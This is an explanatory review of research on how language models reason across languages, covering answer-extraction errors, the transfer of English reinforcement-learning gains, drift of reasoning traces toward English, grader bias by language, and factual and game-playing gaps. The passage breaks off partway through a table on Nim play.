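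Grading programs by running them can also produce errors. Fetanat found that the study's own scorer had never called HumanEval's test function, so programs could pass without being tested. Fetanat withheld the affected scores.

### How format gain can look like a language gap

Suppose a model answers 80% of arithmetic problems correctly in both English and Danish, and boxes half of its answers in each language. If boxing is unrelated to correctness, an extractor that reads only boxed answers scores the model at 40% in both. Training on English problems then raises the boxing rate to 95% in English but only 60% in Danish, without changing any answers. The scores become 76% and 48%. Both gains come entirely from more frequent boxing, but they look like a large improvement in arithmetic that mostly failed to transfer to Danish.

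This explanation is an inference from the English results. Each part of it has some support, but none of the studies here measured boxing and correctness separately in several languages before and after English-only training.

Training can make a model's answers harder for a program to extract, which can look like lost ability. In a small pilot, Lyu compared Llama-3.1-8B with its RL version on 100 questions. With a fixed answer extractor, the RL model scored 19 points lower. Among the answers that were extracted, however, accuracy was 73.8% before training and 75.5% after. The share of answers extracted fell from 90% to 68% on ARC-Challenge and from 70% to 38% on MMLU. The two accuracy figures cover different sets of answers, so they don't prove that ability stayed the same, but most of the apparent loss came from answers that the program failed to extract.

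A trained format can also override what the user asks for. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B put its answer after four hash signs 95.5% of the time when Chang and colleagues requested it. After they trained the model with boxed answers, that rate fell to between 21% and 60% in four of five runs, mostly because the model used a box instead, and rose slightly in the fifth. A Danish test that looks for the number after the word *Svar* ("answer") could also miss boxed answers.

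How often extraction fails also varies by language. In *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning*, Swastik R (2026) asked models about diagrams in English and six Indian languages. For Aya-Vision-8B, the extraction program found no answer in 9.1% of the English responses, 21.9% of those in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, and 54.3% of those in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. When every failure was counted as wrong, the model scored 13.2 points lower in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada than in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. That difference shrank to between 4.1 and 6.2 points when Swastik R either left the failures out or gave them the credit expected from guessing. The study didn't compare models before and after training, so it can't show where the failures came from.

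But unreadable responses in a weaker language often contain no correct answer to recover. For *PluraMath* (2026), people read a sample of mathematics solutions in several languages. The reasoning was less coherent in underrepresented languages, and in all language groups the models often ran out of space before finishing. Giving credit for every response with a missing answer box would hide those failures.

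A lenient regrade may not show how much of a score change comes from answer format. Raj and colleagues tested their multilingual model on questions about a passage, to be answered in the passage's language. Training raised its score from 67.2 to 78.9 in English but lowered it from 36.5 to 17.2 in the Indian languages. A regrade that tolerated extra prose around the answer barely changed the Indian-language result, so a strict extractor wasn't the main cause of the drop. But the share of answers written in English had risen from 8.7% to 91.7%. A correct English answer shares almost no words with a Hindi reference answer, so even the lenient regrade may have counted it as wrong. The model clearly got worse at answering in the requested language, but these scores can't show whether it also understood the passages less well.

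## Does reasoning trained in one language carry over to others?

In 2022, OpenAI reported on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model fine-tuned almost entirely on English data. The model also followed instructions in other languages, and Jan Leike, one of its developers, later said the team still didn't know why. A common guess was that the model uses much of the same internal machinery for different languages. Fine-tuning would then change this shared part, while the parts specific to each language kept translating as before.

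That puzzle came from an earlier model that didn't write long reasoning traces. Researchers have since trained copies of the same reasoning model in different languages and measured what carries over.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, compared SFT with GRPO on Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a small model with no post-training. They translated English mathematics problems and solutions into six other languages and trained a separate copy of the model for each language and method. The table shows each copy's average score on MGSM in ten languages. Before this training, the model averaged 31.8%.

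| Training language | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45.2% | 62.7% |
| Chinese | 46.9% | 66.0% |
| Spanish | 47.6% | 69.4% |
| Russian | 46.7% | 69.5% |
| French | 47.0% | 70.7% |
| Japanese | 47.6% | 70.9% |
| German | 46.3% | 71.5% |

Reinforcement learning on English problems alone raised the Thai score from 17.6% to 61.0%, but the Swahili score only from 7.3% to 9.5%. Even the German-trained copy reached just 15.9% in Swahili. Reasoning seems to carry over mainly to languages the model already understands fairly well.

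A language that starts at 60% has less room to improve than one that starts at 20%. Huang and colleagues therefore also divide each gain by the largest possible gain. If $a$ is the accuracy in one language before training and $a'$ the accuracy afterwards, both in percent, the result is

$$\frac{a'-a}{100-a}$$

Training in German raised Thai from 17.6% to 75.3%, which is 57.7 of a possible 82.4 points, or 70%. Averaged over the ten languages, the figure is 60% for German training and 49% for English training. (One passage in the paper gives 41.2% and 30.9%, but its own table lists those numbers as the differences between reinforcement learning and SFT.)

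Some of these gains probably come from learning the answer format. The untrained model scored 1.2% in Bengali, and SFT on English solutions raised that to 26.2% without showing it any Bengali. On a set of exam questions with up to ten options, the untrained model averaged 5.0%, which is worse than guessing, so the grader must have been unable to read many of its answers. Comparisons between trained copies are safer, since training taught all of them to box their answers.

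The advantage of reinforcement learning also depends on whether the model learns from its own text. The SFT solutions came from elsewhere, while GRPO trains a model on its own attempts. Huang and colleagues collected correct answers from a model after reinforcement learning in German and used them as examples for SFT. SFT on these answers averaged 66.8%, compared with 46.3% for ordinary SFT in German and 71.5% for reinforcement learning. SFT thus achieved about four-fifths of reinforcement learning's extra gain when the examples were close to the model's own writing, although those examples came from a model that had already improved.

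### Why German training beat English training

German leads Japanese and French by less than one point, so English coming last is the more striking result. The English run may have gone badly, since even on English questions the copy trained in English scored 85.8%, compared with 91.0% for the copy trained in German.

MMath500, a harder test with competition problems in six languages, gives a cleaner comparison. Both copies solved about 63% of the problems in English, but on the German versions the German-trained copy solved 60.7% and the English-trained copy 50.9%.

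Huang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reasoning traces. They measured how often each model reasoned in the language of the question.

| Training | English questions | Chinese questions | German questions | Average accuracy, six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.9% | 89.0% | 96.2% | 55.7% |
| Chinese | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| German | 99.7% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 61.4% |
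| German, with a reward for matching the question's language | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 52.0% |

The model trained on German questions never reasoned in German. In the published example, it reasons in English but leaves a few German words, such as *Kekse* (biscuits), untranslated. The model trained on English questions still reasoned in German when the question was in German.

This fits the identification problem. English training can't favour reasoning in English over reasoning in the language of the question, or the reverse, because the two are the same behaviour on an English question. They differ on a German question, and reinforcement learning in German moved the model away from reasoning in German. The change carried over to Chinese questions.

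To test whether the language of the reasoning trace mattered, Huang and colleagues told the model to reason in the question's language and gave half of the reward for doing so. Average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.0%, below that of the English-trained model. Accuracy on Japanese questions fell from 60.1% to 41.6%, but accuracy on English questions hardly changed (62.8% to 62.4%), so the extra reward had not damaged the model's mathematical ability in general. In one problem, where biscuits cost three for a dollar, the model reasoning in German correctly counted 18 sets of three but then priced each set at two dollars instead of one.

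When given the instruction without the reward, the German-trained model still did not use German in its traces, and its average stayed at 60.5%.

The paper's other explanations have less support. Huang and colleagues suggest that German's complex grammar may encourage more general reasoning, but the model trained in Chinese did just as well on MMath500. They also suggest that a model transfers better if training changes its internal representations less. By their measure, though, the German-trained model with the language reward changed less than the English-trained model (1.91 against 2.26) and still scored lower.

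### Does the training language matter in general?

In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with nine models of up to 8 billion parameters and 11 training languages. They trained the models on automatically generated problems in areas such as arithmetic, logic and geometry. They also used an extra reward to control the language of the reasoning traces, which Huang and colleagues had left free in their main runs.

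The advantage of training in German disappeared when the models were rewarded for reasoning in English. On types of task not used in training, English training and German training each raised the average score across 14 languages by 8.7 points. This supports the idea that German had helped by changing the language of the reasoning traces, although the two studies also differ in their models and tasks.

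On familiar kinds of task, training in the language of the test usually worked best, but the size of its advantage varied widely. French scores rose by 25.6 points after training in French and by 24.6 after training in Spanish. Swahili scores rose by 32.2 points after training in Swahili, by 20.5 after training in Telugu (the next best) and by 17.3 after training in English. Dobler and colleagues also found that some combinations of model and training language caused severe losses in other languages, which would not show in an average over nine models.

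Training only in a weak language can fail. In *IRIS* (2026), a study of Hindi and Marathi, reinforcement learning in the weaker language alone stagnated or made the model worse, but adding English problems led to steady improvement. One likely reason is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if none of its sampled answers is right.

Dobler and colleagues also rewarded some models for reasoning in the language of the prompt. A model trained this way only on German prompts could earn the reward by matching the prompt's language or by always using German, so the reward did not determine which rule it learned. When prompted in languages they had not been trained on, models trained on one language used that language in 51% of answers, the prompt's language in 35% and English in 9%. Models trained on all 11 languages consistently matched the prompt's language, even in three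 languages left out of training.

### How a reward for correct answers changes the language of reasoning

Reinforcement learning can move a model's reasoning into English even when every training question is in another language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) introduces the term "cross-lingual collapse" for this. The model's reasoning traces drift towards the language that dominated pretraining, and accuracy rises as this happens.

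In the clearest case, researchers translated the GSM8K arithmetic problems into Ukrainian and trained Llama-3.2-3B Instruct on them with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Ukrainian questions | 53.8% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy on English questions | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| Ukrainian words in traces | 82.9% | 0.3% |
| English words in traces | 16.0% | 96.8% |

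The model hardly improved in English. It mostly learned to use its English reasoning on Ukrainian questions.

A reward that doesn't depend on language can still push a model toward reasoning in English. Suppose the model answers a Ukrainian question 16 times, reasoning in Ukrainian 12 times with 6 correct answers and in English 4 times with 3 correct. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the mean is 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.50. Under GRPO, each correct answer then scores about +0.88 and each wrong one about −1.13, which averages to +0.38 for the English answers and −0.13 for the Ukrainian ones. The update raises the probability of everything in the successful answers, including their language, so the next batch is likely to contain more English.

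The mixture account by Barzdukas and colleagues also suggests why the switch can be sudden. Treat the model as choosing between an English policy with weight $w$ and a Ukrainian policy with weight $1-w$, and let $d$ be the difference in their success rates. Their update rule then changes the English share at the rate

$$2w^2(1-w)^2d$$

This is about 28 times as fast at an English share of 50% as at 5%. In the actual run, English took over between about steps 100 and 250, and accuracy jumped over the same steps. A real model's policies also change during training, so the formula can explain only the rough shape.

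Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a more general result about what such a reward permits. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the trace and $y^*$ the correct answer, the expected reward is

$$\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y^*\mid x,z)$$

A trace affects this sum only through its chance of leading to the right answer. Training can therefore move the traces any distance from ordinary human language without lowering the reward. SFT limits how far they move, because the model also has to predict the wording of the example traces.

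Sullivan and Koller doubt that switching between two human languages counts as drift in their sense, since bilingual people do it too. But the argument about the reward also applies to the Ukrainian case. Nothing in the reward favours Ukrainian, so training can favour English simply because reasoning in English succeeds more often. Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach. That proof counts changes in the final answers as drift, so it doesn't show that keeping the traces in Ukrainian must reduce accuracy.

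The drift also requires the model to produce some English answers that training can reward. The Ukrainian experiment supports this. When the researchers lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.8, which makes unlikely words rarer, 81.2% of the words in the trained model's traces were still Ukrainian. Accuracy rose to 65.6%, compared with 70.9% at temperature 1.0.

Qwen-2.5-1.5B may show the same thing without any intervention. After training on the Ukrainian problems, it solved 75.4% of problems in English and only 39.7% in Ukrainian, so switching to English should have raised its score considerably. But 99.3% of the words in its Ukrainian traces were Ukrainian. Before training, English had made up only 0.7% of the words, compared with 16.0% for the Llama model, and GRPO can't reinforce answers that the model never produces.

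Collapse occurred in 7 of the 15 combinations of three small models and five languages. OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English, collapsed in all five languages. Llama collapsed only in Ukrainian and Qwen only in Thai.

Harder problems can also trigger a shift away from Korean. After 2,000 steps of GRPO on Korean GSM8K problems, 94.0% of the words in Qwen's reasoning were still Korean, but the share was only 14.5% when the training set also included harder problems. SFT on Korean solutions to the same mixture left the share at 96.8%, as expected of a method that imitates its training solutions. But SFT reached only 30.9% accuracy on a set of competition problems, against 46.7% for GRPO.

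Switching languages explains only part of the improvement in Ukrainian. With an added reward for Ukrainian words, the Llama model kept its traces 81.6% Ukrainian and reached 62.5% accuracy, retaining about half of the original 17-point gain.

### Teaching a model to reason in Greek

English reasoning traces are a problem for users who can't read them. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned four models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. They counted a trace as Greek if at least 90% of its letters were Greek. Before fine-tuning, none of 1,000 traces on Greek questions met that threshold. Only 4.2% were purely English, and most mixed the two scripts, using English phrases to connect the reasoning.

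After supervised fine-tuning on Greek problems with Greek reasoning traces, about 98% of traces passed the 90% rule, but that rule doesn't measure whether a Greek reader could follow the reasoning. Accuracy did not improve measurably, and changing only the random seed could move it by 7.7 points.

As a side effect of the first version of this training, Alibaba's Qwen model stopped obeying instructions to reason in English about Greek questions. It had complied every time before fine-tuning, but complied in 0 of 1,000 cases afterwards. It could still reason in English, and did so when the question was in English. It had learned to match the language of its reasoning to the language of the question, regardless of instructions. The original model had a milder version of the opposite problem, using English 72% of the time when told to reason in Greek.

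Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried to fix this by training on language-matched pairs, each combining a Greek problem and trace with the English original and an English trace. The Qwen model then followed the instruction to reason in English 44.8% of the time, OpenAI's Gpt-OSS followed it 62.5% of the time, and the two NVIDIA models never did.

Even this partial repair is less impressive than it looks, because Gpt-OSS had obeyed the instruction about 95% of the time after the earlier Greek training. The matched pairs helped one model and seem to have made another worse. They may be the wrong kind of contrast for this purpose, because every question in them still comes with a trace in its own language, so they include no examples of following an instruction to reason in the other language. All four models obeyed the opposite request, to reason in Greek about an English question, between 83.7%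 and 93.3% of the time.

### What reinforcement learning fixed in the Greek model

SFT also left the Qwen model with poor answer formatting. The model omitted the requested answer line in 24.1% of its responses to Greek questions, and sometimes put the answer in the reasoning trace instead of the response. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then used GRPO on 2,000 prompts to train several versions of this model that differed only in the reward.

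One version rewarded a correct answer, the requested answer line and finishing within the length limit. Another also rewarded writing traces in the right language and following instructions about that language. A control version assigned rewards at random to check whether the content of the reward mattered, since earlier research had found that random rewards could produce much of the usual gain in Qwen models.

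| | Before | Random reward | Correctness, format and length | Also language and obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer line missing | 24.1% | 22.1% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Answer placed in the trace | 3.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Traces in Greek | 98.0% | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Obeys "reason in English" | 44.8% | 44.1% | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy | 73.7% | 74.0% | 77.2% | 77.0% |

The reward nearly eliminated missing answer lines, while the random version hardly changed how often they were missing. This effect is expected, since the reward directly gives credit for including the answer line. Accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, less than the variation between random seeds, partly because the grader could already find many answers outside the requested line.

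More surprisingly, the model kept reasoning in Greek without any reward for doing so. Several things may explain why it didn't collapse as the Llama model did in Ukrainian. Its traces were almost always in Greek at the start, so there was little English to reinforce. The sampling temperature was 0.7, lower than the 0.8 that prevented collapse in Ukrainian. The prompts included both English and Greek questions, and the training was short.

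English may also have offered no advantage. In a separate comparison on the same questions, Kirouane and Petrocheilos changed only the language of the trace, and accuracy differed by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. If Greek and English traces succeed equally often, a reward for correctness doesn't favor either language. The study has one run per reward and doesn't vary these conditions separately, so it doesn't show which of them kept the traces in Greek.

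### When the grader makes more mistakes in one language

A reward for correct answers depends on accurate grading, and graders can make more mistakes in one language than in another. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026) measured this in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, using 80 MGSM problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. Three models answered each problem eight times. They then compared a grader that requires an exact match with one that recognises the same number in different forms. The table shows the share of correct answers that the exact-match grader rejected.

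| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 64.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

In 307 of its 308 rejected Japanese answers, Qwen3-8B had put the number in angle brackets, writing <18> for 18. The other two models had the most answers rejected in English, usually because they put markdown or mathematical symbols around the number. So the language with the most rejected answers depends on how a particular model writes its answers in each language, and isn't always the one with the least training text.

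For Qwen3-8B, the exact-match grader's errors would widen the measured language gap from 20 points to 56. The model solved 94.8% of the English problems and 75.0% of the Japanese ones, but the grader would score it at about 83% and 27%.

The effect on training is less direct, because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. The harm therefore occurs within each Japanese problem, not through comparison with English ones. A correct answer in brackets is treated like the unboxed answer to the chair problem. If other answers to the same problem earn a reward, the bracketed answer gets the same negative score as a wrong one, and training discourages its reasoning as well as its brackets.

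If all the right answers are in brackets, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Zhou and colleagues saw something like this in a run with Qwen3-4B on a single language, where every group of answers received identical rewards in all five recorded steps. They attribute this to the grader, but problems that were too easy or too hard would also have produced identical rewards.

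These errors could also cause cross-lingual collapse. Suppose a model reasons equally well in Japanese and English, but uses brackets only after a Japanese trace. The exact-match grader would reward English traces more often, and GRPO would shift the model towards English even though its English reasoning was no better. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this. It probably doesn't explain the Ukrainian result, since that study used software designed to recognise equivalent mathematical answers. The problem would be more likely with a cruder grader. For example, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found before their reinforcement learning that their scorer read 114.200, which is Greek notation for 114,200, as 114.2.

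Changing how the model writes its answers can remove the grading errors. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to give a bare number and tested it on 20 new problems in each of three languages. The exact-match grader rejected no correct answers, but accuracy was still higher in English (87.5%) than in Japanese (72.5%).

In a separate test, ordinary GRPO training did not remove the grading errors. Accuracy rose from 64.7% to 73.5%, while the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest grading error rates grew from 41.7 to 50.0 points. The growth in the gap could easily be chance, since the test had only 17 problems and 68 answers per model, but there was no sign that training on more problems had made the grader's error rates more similar across languages.

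## Is the capability missing in the weaker language, or present but unused?

The Llama model that learned to reason in English about Ukrainian problems must already have had much of the arithmetic ability it seemed to lack in Ukrainian. But further training always leaves some doubt about what it added. Changing only the prompt, without further training, is a cleaner test.

### What each answer predicts

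If a capability is missing from the model altogether, no rewording, hint or change of reasoning language should bring it back. If the capability is there but a Danish prompt fails to call it up, one of these changes should recover it without any training. The share of the gap that a change recovers is

$$R=\frac{s_{\text{changed}}-s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{strong}}-s_{\text{weak}}}$$

Suppose a model solves 90% of problems in English and 60% in Danish, but 84% of the Danish problems when it reasons in English. Then $R$ is (84 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 80%.

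If a hint works on this test without giving away the answer, the model had what it needed. Failure is weaker evidence, because another hint might still work.

A high $R$ also needs a control. Reasoning step by step helps in any language, so the gain from English reasoning should be compared with the gain from Danish reasoning. Even if English reasoning helps more, the model may simply do nearly everything best in English. A model that never learned to write a coherent Danish solution does lack something in Danish, even if it can solve the problem by reasoning in English.

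It also matters whether the model fails to understand the question or fails to reason about it. A model that takes *stykket* ("apiece") to mean the whole order will solve the wrong problem, even if it reasons correctly in English.

### Why a model may store the same fact separately

The clearest cases of knowledge tied to one language seem to be factual. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay et al., 2025) found that several models could name the country Rashed Al Shashai comes from when asked in Arabic, but not in English or Swahili. On a set of such questions, Llama-3-70B was wrong 2.4% of the time in the country's own language and 9.9% of the time in other languages. But these figures probably overstate what the model knows, because a model that has never heard of Al Shashai could still guess Saudi Arabia when the question is in Arabic.

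The same kind of guessing may affect how models store facts. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained small models from scratch on the birth and death years and cities of invented people. They wrote these facts in two artificial languages that shared only names, years and cities. Some people, the "celebrities", appeared in both languages, and everyone else in only one. The researchers then asked for each fact in the language the model had never seen it in.

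Most models recalled facts almost perfectly in the original language, even with new wording. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, and it rose with the share of celebrities. Without any celebrities, a model could still get 99% of birth years right, but only 55% of death years and about 9% of cities. There were 20 possible birth years, 30 death years and 100 cities, so all three results beat random guessing.

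Blum and colleagues explain the differences by how much the language of a sentence reveals about the answer. Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than English texts do. Early in training, before a model has learned who was born where, the language therefore helps it guess the city. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For language $L$ and answer $A$, it is

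$$I(L;A)=\sum_{l,a}p(l,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(l,a)}{p(l)\,p(a)}$$

Suppose there are equally many Spanish and English sentences, and the answer is always one of two cities. If Madrid is the answer in 80% of the Spanish sentences and 20% of the English ones, the language carries 0.28 bits of information about the city. It carries none if Madrid is the answer half the time in both languages.

To test this explanation, the researchers added the same new people to the training data in two ways. One version evened out how often each year or city occurred in the two languages, and the other exaggerated the existing differences. Neither version added celebrities. Transfer was consistently worse when the differences were exaggerated. Because the researchers changed the correlation themselves, this is good evidence that a correlation between facts and language causes models to store facts separately.

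That correlation alone doesn't determine how well transfer works, because the language also has to be easy to recognise. In another experiment, where the model processed text letter by letter, transfer was better when both languages used lower-case letters than when the second used capitals, although the sentences were otherwise the same. In a version where no single word identified the language, adding more ways to phrase each fact improved transfer, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not.

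Language is thus a spurious cue in pretraining too, and training on the same facts in both languages weakens the cue. The evidence that this happens in full-sized models is weaker. Blum and colleagues measured how similar a model's internal states are when it processes the same fact in two languages. In the small models, this similarity correlated with transfer at 0.97. In Gemma-2-2B, it predicted which real questions the model would answer correctly with a score of about 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Real languages also have grammar and related words, which the artificial ones lacked.

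A separately stored fact is hard to classify as missing or unused. The network contains it, but a question in the other language doesn't retrieve it. A model that writes out its reasoning might retrieve it by switching languages, but the small models in this study had no opportunity to do this.

### Facts that fail to cross between scripts

If easily recognised languages encourage separate storage, facts learned in one script should be especially hard to recall in another. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) looked for this effect in five large reasoning models. They used two tests. ECLeKTic contains questions about topics that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the test's 12 languages, and MultiLoKo contains questions about local knowledge from around the world.

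A regression controlled for differences between models, question sets, and how well each model reads the question's language. Models were 12 points more likely to answer a question correctly on ECLeKTic, and 13 points on MultiLoKo, when its script matched that of the fact's source language. Once script was accounted for, sharing a language family, or even being the same language, made no significant difference.

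These models nearly always reasoned in English already, so telling them to would not have helped. Bandarkar and colleagues instead started the model's reasoning trace with a hint, the name of the key person, place or thing as written in the source language. For an English question about a Serbian monastery, the trace would open with the monastery's Serbian name. A control used the same opening words without the name.

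| Model | Different script: control | Different script: with name | Same script: control | Same script: with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 20.7% | 24.8% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.1% | 28.6% | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6% | 24.7% | 30.1% | 31.2% |

The name given as a hint helped mainly where the scripts differed, so the models had some of these facts but had failed to connect them to the name in the question. But the hint closed only 38% of the gap between same-script and different-script questions for Qwen, 20% for GPT-OSS and 13% for GLM. Every model also answered fewer than a third of the same-script questions correctly, so many of the facts may not be in the models.

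Some of the difference may also come from the test. Rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script, so the translated question can be ambiguous. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect their regression. They argue that it doesn't affect the hint experiment, which compares answers to the same questions. But restoring the original name could also help by removing the ambiguity.

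Bandarkar and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about what a transliterated name might refer to. This was meant to help the models use knowledge they already had, not to teach them the facts in the test. Qwen3-30B improved from 18.1% to 18.9% on ECLeKTic, and from 15.1% to 16.3% on questions in non-Latin scripts. These gains are small, but the researchers expect reinforcement learning to work better.

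### Recovering facts by switching language

Larger gains are possible when the baseline is a direct answer. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without further training. They used ECLeKTic and CLIKE, a test whose facts Wikipedia covers in every language tested. The table shows the gain over answering directly in the language of the question.

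| Method | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in the language of the question | +7 points | +6 points |
| Switch to English | +12 points | +9 points |
| Consider where the fact comes from, then choose a language | +16 points | +15 points |

Reasoning accounts for less than half of the largest gains, so the change of language matters too. English was not the best choice overall, which is evidence that the recovery doesn't come only from English being the stronger language. On ECLeKTic, letting the model choose the language worked slightly better (53.1%) than telling it to use the fact's source language (51.0%).

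English questions also benefited on CLIKE, but less than Arabic ones. When the model considered the fact's origin and chose a language, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.5% in English and from 43.3% to 67.0% in Arabic, which narrowed the gap from 23.2 points to 8.5. For Japanese questions, switching to English raised accuracy from 39.3% to 67.2%, about the same as letting the model choose (66.8%).

Models can recall some facts in the language of the question if they are given enough attempts. With 13 attempts in that language, at least one answer was right for 76.3% of CLIKE questions on average. With one attempt in each of 13 languages, the figure was 86.9%. Both figures overstate what the models know, because 13 attempts allow many guesses, and guesses in different languages are likely to be more varied. Picking out the right answer is also difficult. Counting a question as correct if any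 of the 13 languages produced a right answer raised accuracy by 31 points over direct answering, but a majority vote raised it by only about 18.

Repeated attempts can help because a model may have the same knowledge in two languages but less confidence in one. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, describe this with a simple formula. If $z_k$ is the model's score for answer $k$, the probability of giving that answer is

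$$p_k=\frac{e^{\alpha z_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha z_j}}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ brings the probabilities closer together without changing which answer is most likely. Suppose a question has one right answer and three equally likely wrong ones, and $\alpha$ is half as large in Danish as in English. A right answer with a probability of 97% in English would have 77% in Danish, and one with 70% would have 47%. Both would still win a vote if the model answered enough times. But if the model can't recall the fact in Danish, its most likely answer will usually be wrong, and voting will then make it wrong more consistently.

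To see which happens, Piratla and colleagues took ten answers to each question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. As they combined more answers, the results in different languages moved closer together. They estimate that the gap reflects lower confidence, not different knowledge, for about 90% of ECLeKTic questions and about 95% of questions in an exam set that mixes languages within each question. In one example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti, the subject of an article available only in Hindi, was established. The correct year is 1992, and the model's answers averaged 1991.7, with a standard deviation of 8.4 years. A model without this knowledge would be unlikely to average so close to the correct year.

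Those percentages measure whether a model's answers agree between languages. Wrong answers can also agree, so the percentages are not the share of missing facts that a vote would recover. Transfer scores improved by at most 12 points.

In large models, part of the gap on factual questions comes from knowledge that the model has but doesn't use. On tests like CLIKE, this may account for most of the gap. The evidence for this is weaker for obscure facts in another script, where a direct hint recovered only a point or two.

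### One model playing itself in eight languages

Testing a skill separately from factual knowledge requires a task that doesn't depend on knowing much about the world. *Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) used games. Two copies of the same model played each other, each receiving the rules and game state in its own language. The languages were English, Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hebrew, Malay and Chinese. Native speakers checked the translations, and board positions, cards and move format stayed the same. If language made no difference, the two sides should have won about equally often.

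The three models were small, with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-4B and Ministral 3 3B. They played 518,400 games in total. For each pair of languages, the copies played 400 games with one language going first and 400 with the other. The win-loss margin of language $A$ over language $B$ is

$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{W-L}{N}$$

where $W$ and $L$ are the games that $A$ won and lost, and $N$ is the total number of games, including draws. If English wins 440 games against German, loses 280 and draws 80, its margin is 160/800, or 0.20. Averaging a language's margins against the other seven gives its mean margin, which can range from −1 to 1. The language gap is the difference between the highest and lowest mean margins.

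| Game | Task | Gemma | Qwen | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | Divide 20 troops among three battlefields | 0.44 | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| Nim | Take the last object from a set of piles | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| TicTacToe | Complete a line of three | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| SimpleTak | Connect two opposite sides of a board | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate or betray over ten rounds | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
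| Kuhn Poker | Bet with a three-card deck | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

English was strong for all three models, and Hebrew was consistently among the weakest languages. Languages with more web text generally did better, but Malay beat Hebrew in every model despite having less text, and Gemma's weakest language in both TicTacToe and SimpleTak was German, which has plenty of training text.

Two features of the experiment may widen the gaps. Each model was instructed to reason in the language of the game, which it might not do by default, and a model lost immediately if it made an invalid move and failed to correct it. In Kuhn Poker, 20.9% of Ministral's moves in Hebrew were invalid, compared with 9.3% in English. But some differences were clearly in judgement. Ministral folded the highest card in the deck, which cannot lose, 23.7% of the time in Hebrew and 16.3% in English.

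Cheng and colleagues then kept Gemma's prompts in a weak language and changed only the language of its reasoning. The table shows the change that helped most in each game.

| Game | Prompt language | Mean margin before | Mean margin after | Best language's margin | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TicTacToe | German | −0.22 | +0.20, reasoning in English | +0.25 | 89.4% |
| SimpleTak | German | −0.21 | +0.05, reasoning in English | +0.22 | 60.5% |
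| Kuhn Poker | Chinese | −0.03 | −0.01, reasoning in French | +0.02 | 49.3% |

In the two board games, Gemma evidently understood the German prompts well enough to play much better than it did. Its weakness was mostly in the German reasoning. The Kuhn Poker result is weak evidence either way, because 49% of such a small gap is only about two extra net wins per 100 games.

Reasoning in Spanish recovered only 17.0% of the gap in TicTacToe and 11.6% in SimpleTak. If German had been blocking a skill that Gemma could use freely in any other language, Spanish should have recovered more of it. It seems more likely that Gemma is best at these games in English. So these results show that a German-speaking user could already get better play from Gemma, but not that Gemma could learn to play equally well while reasoning in German.

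### Knowing how to win at Nim

Nim can separate knowing a strategy from carrying it out. Each game began with piles of three, four and five objects, and the player who took the last object won. The known solution is to write the pile sizes in binary and leave the opponent with an even number of ones in every column. The starting piles are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single one, so the only winning first move is to take two objects from the pile of three, which leaves 001, 100 and 101. A player choosing at random among the 12 legal first moves would pick the winning one 8.3% of the time.

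Cheng and colleagues counted how often the game logs mentioned the strategy by name and how often the first player made the winning move.

| Language | Qwen: mentions | Qwen: winning first move | Ministral: mentions | Ministral: winning first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 150,005 | 80.8% | 538,093 | 34.6% |
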